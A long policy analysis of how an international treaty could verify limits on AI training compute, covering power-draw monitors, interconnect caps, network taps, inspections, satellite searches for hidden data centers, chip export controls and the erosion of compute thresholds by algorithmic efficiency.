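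The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, without having been trained on examples of the disguise it was tested on. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights, and hid the updates among stretches of inference. The classifier caught this disguise less often (95% confidence interval 48% to 88%), but the detection rate rose to at least 98% once the researchers added a rule for detecting the dip.

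*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. On the test day it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if this one held, a data center with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

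Kimpson also tested whether his monitor could be compromised by tampering with the recordings of permitted work used to set its alarm level. He added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of those recordings. In one test where training and inference ran side by side, the monitor then missed all the training, and no alarm revealed the fault. Running some training openly to test the monitor would not have revealed it either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. An operator who can influence the verifier's initial recordings may therefore not need to deceive it again.

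Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The probes also have to stay clamped to hardware in somebody else's building, so the method still requires access.

### Limiting and recording traffic between chips

Machines training a large model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. Machines that run a finished model for customers, which is called inference, can work separately, each receiving questions and sending answers. A verifier could therefore cap the data flowing between groups of chips at a level that is enough for inference but severely hampers training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

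Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would take roughly 100 gigabytes per second of traffic for each group of chips, while inference would take about one megabyte per second. They also built a prototype from two machines with two older Nvidia chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation sent up to 700 kilobytes per second. Based on these results, they proposed a limit of one megabyte per second.

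A violator can use training methods that communicate less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one called DiLoCo, in which each machine trains alone for 500 steps before the machines combine their results. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still large enough to trigger the alarm. A hard cap on traffic looks less secure. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take about 116 days to send and 100 gigabytes about 28 hours. The original run needed less than an hour and a half at its measured speed. If the two runs did the same amount of training, DiLoCo would cut the slowdown from about 2,000-fold to about 20-fold, which a patient state might accept.

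The prototype ran in software on the operator's own machines, and its developers call it "trivially spoofable" in that form. They did not test it on LoRA fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a limit that permits inference may also permit much of reinforcement learning.

A network tap records what travels over a cable as well as how much. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one that would sit on every connection between a data center and the outside world and send the verifier only a hash of each piece of traffic. The operator would store the full traffic. The verifier could later demand a random sample, which would go to a secure facility that re-runs the work and checks that the declared model produces those outputs. By the same arithmetic as for chips, if 0.1% of the records were misreported, checking 3,200 samples would have a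 96% chance of exposing it.

An operator could try to smuggle data out in places a hash does not cover, such as the exact timing of messages or unused parts of their address labels. The device would overwrite these using random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither controls them. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. As a result, neither side has to trust a chip that the other made. The design builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in the 2025 Oxford Martin report on AI verification.

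A tap at the edge of the data center would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out, but would not prevent the run itself. It also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that no other connection exists. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya and colleagues stress that taps can be fitted to existing data centers, which would avoid waiting years for a new generation of chips. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built one.

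Other groups, including the hardware firm Amodo Design, have made prototypes of simpler taps. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering work that the approach needs, rating four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track.

If taps did work, they could be used to check some limits on use. A record of requests and answers could expose an operator who runs a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Cankaya's system overview treats this as the hardest violation it considers. But the record would not show what people did with the answers, such as whether an officer read the model's recommendation before firing a missile.

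### Inspectors, cameras and the off switch

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and look for damaged seals, and cameras can show whether anyone carries hardware away, but neither can determine what a chip is calculating.

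A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore combine continuous on-site monitoring with declarations of what the chips are doing and re-runs of the declared work. It cites the IAEA as a precedent for continuous monitoring, since the agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors worldwide. A large forbidden run also needs engineers, and one of them might reveal it, although Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

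The largest unsolved problem is tampering by a state. A government could open the verifier's devices, study copies of them in secret for years and try an attack only once it works reliably. Cankaya doubts that full protection against this will exist in the near future, if ever, so he proposes watching the equipment continuously with guards, cameras and sensors. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that states could verify many agreements soon if they granted enough physical access. It is unclear how much access rivals would grant.

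If the two sides cannot agree on how to check what the chips are computing, they can switch the chips off and monitor them. Chips cannot compute without power, so the verifier only has to confirm that the racks have no power and that the chips are still in them. A power meter, seals and cameras may be enough for this, and nobody has to trust the firmware or read a customer's data. But the owner loses everything the chips would have produced, and could expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on. Shutdown suits an agreed halt better than a limit that lets ordinary business continue, though it could also cover chips for which there is no monitoring equipment.

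### A log of declared work for hackers

A ministry could keep a similar register for its hackers, with a hash of every program they write, and inspectors could examine a random sample of the programs in a sealed room. This might ease the problem that a cyber weapon becomes useless once a rival has read its code.

The register would still have little value, because there is no total to check it against. A verifier of AI limits can compare declared work with what the known chips could have done in the same period, and a forbidden run above a high threshold would leave a large share of that capacity unaccounted for. But writing malware takes very little computing time. If a ministry with 10,000 computers accounted for 99.9% of their running time, the rest would equal ten computers running full time, which is more than enough for a small team of hackers.

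For cyber weapons, the closest existing equivalent to a network tap in a data center is the network traffic logs that many organisations keep to detect intruders. These logs belong to the victim and help establish who carried out an attack, but they contain no information about weapons a state has ready and has not used. Hacking by large AI models in a declared data center would be an exception, since a network tap there would record the models' instructions and output.

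## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

Inspectors can sample a declared data center repeatedly and still miss a training run on undeclared chips. The argument's third premise is that a state could not hide enough chips to matter without seriously risking discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten tested this by asking how small a hidden data center can be before each search method stops working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

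They divide verification into three problems: stopping monitored data centers from breaking the agreement, making sure every new chip goes to a monitored data center, and finding existing chips elsewhere. The eight proposals they compared focus more on monitored data centers than on new or hidden chips.

Hidden chips become harder to find as thresholds fall, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Monitored data centers stay manageable. A lower threshold means more sites to inspect and higher costs, but no site becomes harder to check, because inspectors check each chip individually and can cut the power if all else fails. New chips also stay manageable, because they come from a handful of factories.

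### What gives a data center away

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of four sizes. The table adds the largest training run each site could complete in a year if every chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Largest run in a year | Cooling visible from above, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | A very large cooling plant |
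| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

The power figures are rounded to one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is about right for the newest hardware. A site with 10,000 actual H100s would draw 17 to 20 MW with cooling, so it would be somewhat easier to find.

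A site in the top row is hard to overlook. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site about twice that size, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents.

The best clue to an undeclared data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is a cooling system that is too large for the building. The chips need only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but removing their heat takes cooling towers or large chillers. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, so they usually stand beside much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

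The mismatch disappears at 1,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and many supermarkets and mid-size offices have them too. At 100, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would show the same ordinary-looking equipment, and a state can refuse to let aircraft fly over.

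Electricity records can also help identify data centers, which draw a nearly constant amount of power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. A verifier could investigate that many sites, but a list of sites with large, steady power use would also include smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States alone, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

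An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers demand more than 0.1 MW of power, and millions of American businesses have a similar demand. Electricity records also belong to the utilities, so a verifier can use them only if the other state cooperates. The records are most useful together with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may use a suspicious amount of power.

Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals work only close to the site. They can help confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground building, but they cannot be used to search a country.

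Staff who talk, or records of purchases and building permits, may reveal a secret site that instruments miss, but a smaller site has fewer staff and generates less paperwork. If each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 95% with 300 people and 26% with 30. These chances would be lower if the government chose its staff for loyalty.

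### Four small data centers

The 10 MW figure for satellites is less certain than it appears in the table, because it comes from a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centers from other buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed every smaller one.

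Only four data centers in the test were below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A classifier that caught a third of small sites would miss all four about 20% of the time. The test included no data center between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which recognition fails could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not to establish the smallest size anyone could detect. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in published research.

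Recognising a data center in a photograph is also easier than searching a country for one. A classifier that recognises most data centers may still wrongly flag many other buildings. If a country has a million buildings of roughly the right size and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, investigators would have to check 10,000 false leads before they could conclude that nothing was hidden.

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from news reports or permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes their warning that some data centers will be too obscure for any news report or database to mention. They add that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Their caution therefore extends to sites with up to ten times the power at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed.

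### When the owner is hiding the site

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if somebody is, verifiers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, but they stress that there is little research on concealment and that their range is very uncertain.

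A site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and a site with 100,000 could do it in 29. A government worried about a determined cheat therefore could not rely on searching for buildings to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the smaller site almost eight years, which is probably too long to be useful, but the larger site could finish it in about 290 days.

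*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state could train AI on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but that the constant need for repairs makes this a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty.

Repairs are a problem for hidden sites on land too. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours. Replacing failed parts takes deliveries and technicians, which give a verifier more chances to learn about the site.

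The number of chips in the world also limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to be able to trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a named company. A limit of about a million chips is too loose to help much, because if one state held them all and each were equivalent to one H100, they could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is above every threshold in the eight proposals.

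### Following chips from the factory

Because buildings are hard to find, verifiers could follow the chips instead, using the factory tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. If it works, a state cannot add to its hidden stock, and verifiers have to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. A state might be able to run a secret factory if cruder chips became good enough, but the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

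This is a strong reply because it means monitoring a few factories instead of searching every building in a country, and because a lower threshold does not make an individual chip harder to record.

Owners can declare the chips they already have when an agreement starts, and verifiers can check the declarations against sales records, but a state that planned to cheat could have started hiding chips years earlier. The hidden chips would become less useful as some failed and newer ones overtook the rest, but better algorithms would reduce the number of old chips that a dangerous model needs. A government considering a treaty would have to guess which effect would be faster.

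Koopmanschap and Barten also assess the technology as if governments would use it properly. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or respond to violations. Both questions have come up in practice, because the United States has been trying to track advanced chips since it restricted their sale to China in 2022.

### Export controls as a test

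The controls are a useful test of chip tracking, although they differ from a treaty. They are unilateral, so China has no duty to help enforce them. Sellers and buyers both gain from a forbidden sale, and American inspectors cannot count the chips in Chinese data centers. A treaty would presumably give inspectors much better access. But a government that broke a treaty would have more money and better protection than most smugglers.

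The results so far are poor. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during the previous year. Its median estimate of 140,000 is a small share of world production, but enough to fill fourteen sites of 10,000 chips each. With a range this wide, a verifier can't tell whether smuggling could supply one hidden site, at the edge of what satellites can recognise, or dozens.

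Chinese companies may also get chips without bringing them into China. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials suspected Chinese firms of acquiring the banned chips through subsidiaries abroad.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, involves both problems. Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* describes allegations that the company imported huge numbers of Nvidia chips, which ended up in data centers in the region or possibly in mainland China. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. But Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire,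 an export-control specialist, argued that the listing "has ZERO effect" because the Commerce Department had left out the key provision.

Enforcement had already stalled inside the government. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said that President Trump had approved action three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held it up. NDTV's *Trump Official Lutnick Stalled Crackdown On Nvidia Chip Diversions To China*, which summarises the same reporting, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in a Situation Room meeting about his department's resistance. If the sources are right, officials had enough evidence to want a crackdown but still failed to get one, and better tracking would not have solved that problem.

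### Checking where a chip is

One proposed remedy is the Chip Security Act. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell the government if chips turned up somewhere they shouldn't be.

The leading method for locating a chip uses signal travel time. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 45 milliseconds.

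Any delay in the equipment makes the chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest owner might occasionally fail the check. A smuggler cannot make the chip seem closer by speeding up the signal. The weak point is the key, since somebody who extracted it could answer from a different machine in the right place.

Location checks would fill a large gap, because researchers can trace most chips to an owner but fewer than half to a building. They would be less useful for finding hidden chips. A chip that stops responding may be in a secret data center, in storage or broken, and the verifier wouldn't know where to look for it. Older chips may lack the necessary security features. The act would also cover only American exports, so an agreement between the United States and China would need equivalent checks for Huawei's chips.

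A location check also wouldn't catch a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they are supposed to be.

### The rule on rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, deals with this problem in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows the site will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The bureau also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

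The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to TechCrunch. In a year, 750 H100s could perform about 10^25 FLOP.

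Regulators could not enforce a threshold that low with satellites. The customers also share data centers with others, so even a complete map of the world's data centers would not show who was renting 750 chips. The bureau therefore relies on records. Exporters must obtain evidence that the data center has checked who owns its customers. If the data center refuses to provide that evidence, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

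Two features of the rule would be useful in a treaty. First, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later begins to serve a restricted customer, so it covers some of the older stock that factory tracking misses. Second, the rule adds together the capacity of linked data centers that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting chips between two buildings.

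Other features of the rule would worry a treaty partner. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, notes that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, so someone has to check what the chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

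It is too early to know whether the rule works. It took effect on November 19, and data centers that already serve restricted customers have 90 days from that date to get a license. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give investigators two figures to compare. A site that reported importing 1,000 chips but used enough power for 10,000 would be worth inspecting.

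### Training spread over many sites

A state could also split a training run across many small sites, using methods such as DiLoCo to reduce the data the sites must exchange.

In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers across three continents. The company reported that the chips spent 83% of their time computing and the rest waiting for one another. When all the servers were in the United States, the figure was 96%. This suggests that distance between servers slows training surprisingly little.

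The run was small, however. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a model processes at a time. INTELLECT-1 trained on a trillion tokens:

6 × 10^10 weights × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

(The first number includes the six operations.) That is about a seventeenth of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest total at which any of the eight proposals would prohibit a training run, and less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. Larger distributed runs have followed. But a run on 14 servers is weak evidence of how efficiently a state could train a much bigger model on tens of thousands of chips, because training a bigger model involves exchanging more data, and using more machines creates more chances for one to fail.

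Spreading undeclared chips across more sites makes each site harder to find, but it also gives verifiers more chances to find one. The chance of finding at least one site is calculated the same way as the chance of catching a violation through random checks at declared data centers.

Suppose a state divides 30,000 chips among 30 sites of 1,000, and each site has a 5% chance of discovery. The chance that verifiers find at least one site is 79%. With 300 sites of 100 chips and a 1% chance each, it is 95%. Splitting the chips among more sites helps the state avoid any discovery only if the risk at each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. These figures assume that each site's discovery is independent of the others, which probably isn't true. An informant in the procurement office could expose all 300 sites, while a method that cannot recognise one small site is unlikely to recognise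 the others.

Spreading chips across many sites does not hide their purchase. A verifier who tracks chips from the factory can tell that 30,000 are missing without knowing whether they are in one building or 300. Low-bandwidth training, which lets distant sites work together, therefore weakens satellite searches much more than factory tracking.

Some proposals would also monitor very small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list a draft agreement under which monitoring begins at 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Nobody could find a cluster of that size from outside, so such a rule depends on honest declarations and complete records of who bought the chips.

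### Looking for a hidden cyber unit

A team of thirty hackers needs an office, ordinary computers and a few kilowatts of electricity. Satellite images and power records would look the same whether the team wrote malware or tax software. Every method of searching for data centers works less well on smaller sites, and a cyber unit is already too small for most of them. Growth would not make the unit easier to detect, because it would only look like a larger office.

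Human sources can still reveal a hidden cyber unit, and so can its attacks. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant studied years of intrusions and traced them to a Chinese military unit, which it placed in a 12-story building in Shanghai. A unit that had built its weapons but not yet used them would have left no intrusions to study.

A container with 100 H100-equivalents is about as hard to identify from above as the hackers' office, but its chips, unlike the hackers' laptops, can be traced from the factory. At that size, how much easier AI limits are to verify than cyber limits depends almost entirely on how complete the factory and sales records are.

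## How better algorithms shrink the computing power needed

A hidden container of 100 H100-equivalents matters only if 100 chips can train something that an agreement forbids. That is far too few to train today's leading models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and 100 H100s would need about 80 years to do that much computation.

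The compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling because developers find better training methods and prepare better data. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, even when much of it comes from the data. A method that needs half the compute to reach the same performance is twice as efficient.

A compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, so it permits more capable models as algorithms become more efficient. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today, and governments cap training at 10^26 to leave a margin. If efficiency triples every year, the same model will need only 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years. A developer could then train it in a declared, inspected data center without breaking the agreement. A cheating state would also need fewer hidden chips to train it.

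Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments would have to lower the cap and monitor smaller clusters. He expects limits on compute to become unworkable if progress continues until a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. It uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Performance here means how well a model predicts text. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text before developers refine it.

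Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a broader measure of ability. They put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, and related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three such families gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models:

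e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute requirement fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on k, which is based on only twelve models. One model family alone gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Barnett also works, does not use k. It takes a series of scores on an index of benchmarks and measures how fast the least compute any model had used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. These are rates of catching up, because they start from the first model to reach a score and track how much less compute later models use to match it.

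The estimated yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score ranges from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the score, which is hard to take at face value. At the score with the highest rate, Grok 3 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. However, the estimated decline remains steep when Grok 3 is excluded. One critic, replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on a forum, called the method unreliable but still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year. MIRI's own overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

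Estimates from 2026 still differ widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the threefold and sixfold estimates, guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and found that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of those two parts are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

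*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) reports that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But hardware, pricing and models designed to run more cheaply explain much of that decline, and the rest is close to the historical rate for pre-training.

### Which rate a treaty should assume

Part of the disagreement comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so Ho and colleagues (2025) left out distilled models. MIRI kept them because a developer who is catching up would use every available shortcut.

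I think the rate that matters for a treaty depends on whether a model with the forbidden ability already exists. If one does, other developers can train on its outputs, a method called distillation, and the catch-up rates of 16 to 60 are the relevant ones. If the treaty comes first, there is no such model to learn from, and a rate of 3 to 10 seems more plausible. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to reproduce existing abilities, but copying alone doesn't let a developer surpass the original model. Governments that wait until a dangerous model exists before agreeing to a limit would therefore have less time before the limit stopped working.

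Even some of the lower estimates may be too high. The 2024 study wrongly assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Ho accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

A verifier has to plan for the most efficient cheat rather than the industry average. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer used to reach one modest score fell 50-fold between January 2023 and early 2025. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. They also found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Inspectors who count a state's chips still cannot see how well its engineers use them. In this respect AI already resembles cyber weapons, which depend more on skill than on equipment.

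### From 100,000 chips to 10,000

Suppose that training a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until N chips are enough is

log(100,000 ÷ N) ÷ log r

The table assumes that the length of the run and the hardware stay the same.

| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 | Until 100 |
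|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Satellites reliably reveal only sites with about 10,000 chips or more, even when nobody is hiding them. The third column therefore shows that a search for buildings would remain useful for roughly seven months to two years.

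A state willing to train more slowly could shorten these times. Stretching a 100-day run to a full year cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 3.65, the same reduction as about 14 months of algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate.

Progress may also be less smooth than the table implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes. A secret breakthrough of this kind could move a state from one column to the next within months, and its treaty partners would see no new construction.

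### The argument that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated. Smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs instead of raw computing power. Countries now compete on how widely they use AI as well as on who trains the best model. The comment's main example is DeepSeek, which had less compute than its American rivals but released highly competitive models at much lower cost.

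Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed. About 1,100 H100s could do that training in 100 days, and a satellite search might well have missed a site of that size. On the index that MIRI used, the model scored 65.9, compared with 21.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. The estimate probably understates the total compute, because such figures generally leave out later stages of training, experiments and the compute used for any model that supplied training data.

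The evidence is less favourable to Chatham House for the very best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which rose almost 5,000-fold between the leading models at the start and end of their data. Shared efficiency gains were only 7.5-fold. Their data ends in March 2025, though, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities then kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

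Chatham House is also writing about export controls, which are meant to keep China behind the United States. Those controls have failed if China catches up after three years, but a treaty that delayed a dangerous model for three years might still be worth having. Chatham House itself recommends compute thresholds as one layer of control, together with restrictions on who can query powerful models and checks on cloud companies' customers.

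### Whether the largest computers stay ahead

One reply to the problem of rising efficiency is that it helps every developer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer get more from the compute it already has. In their example, the developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, after efficiency has risen further, and by then the leader has a more advanced capability.

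New dangers would appear first at the largest sites, which are the easiest to find and inspect. Officials would then have some time to respond before smaller developers caught up, which would be useful to governments before they agree on a limit.

A working cap would remove much of this warning. The largest developers would have to stop at the cap, so they would no longer discover dangerous capabilities ahead of the rest. Once better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for such a capability to below the cap, every party with enough permitted chips could reach it at about the same time. A state with a hidden cluster somewhat above the cap might reach it first.

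### Gains that appear only at large scale

Another reply is that small clusters cannot get the full benefit of the new methods. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models using old and new designs, and found that larger training runs gained more from replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI gives the gain as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

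Some improvements depend on scale more than others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a 10- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer at large scale, but no training gain from multi-query attention, a technique that changes how a model handles its input.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured progress came from running the same few ideas on ever larger computers. A cap on compute would end that source of progress, so the computing power needed might fall more slowly than the table suggests. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest rates.

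This result is a much weaker reason to ignore small clusters. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Even if it holds, the proposals all cap total training compute at 10^24 FLOP or higher, so a hidden cluster big enough to break a cap would also be big enough to benefit from the large-scale gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies measurements of efficiency at several scales as data that researchers still need.

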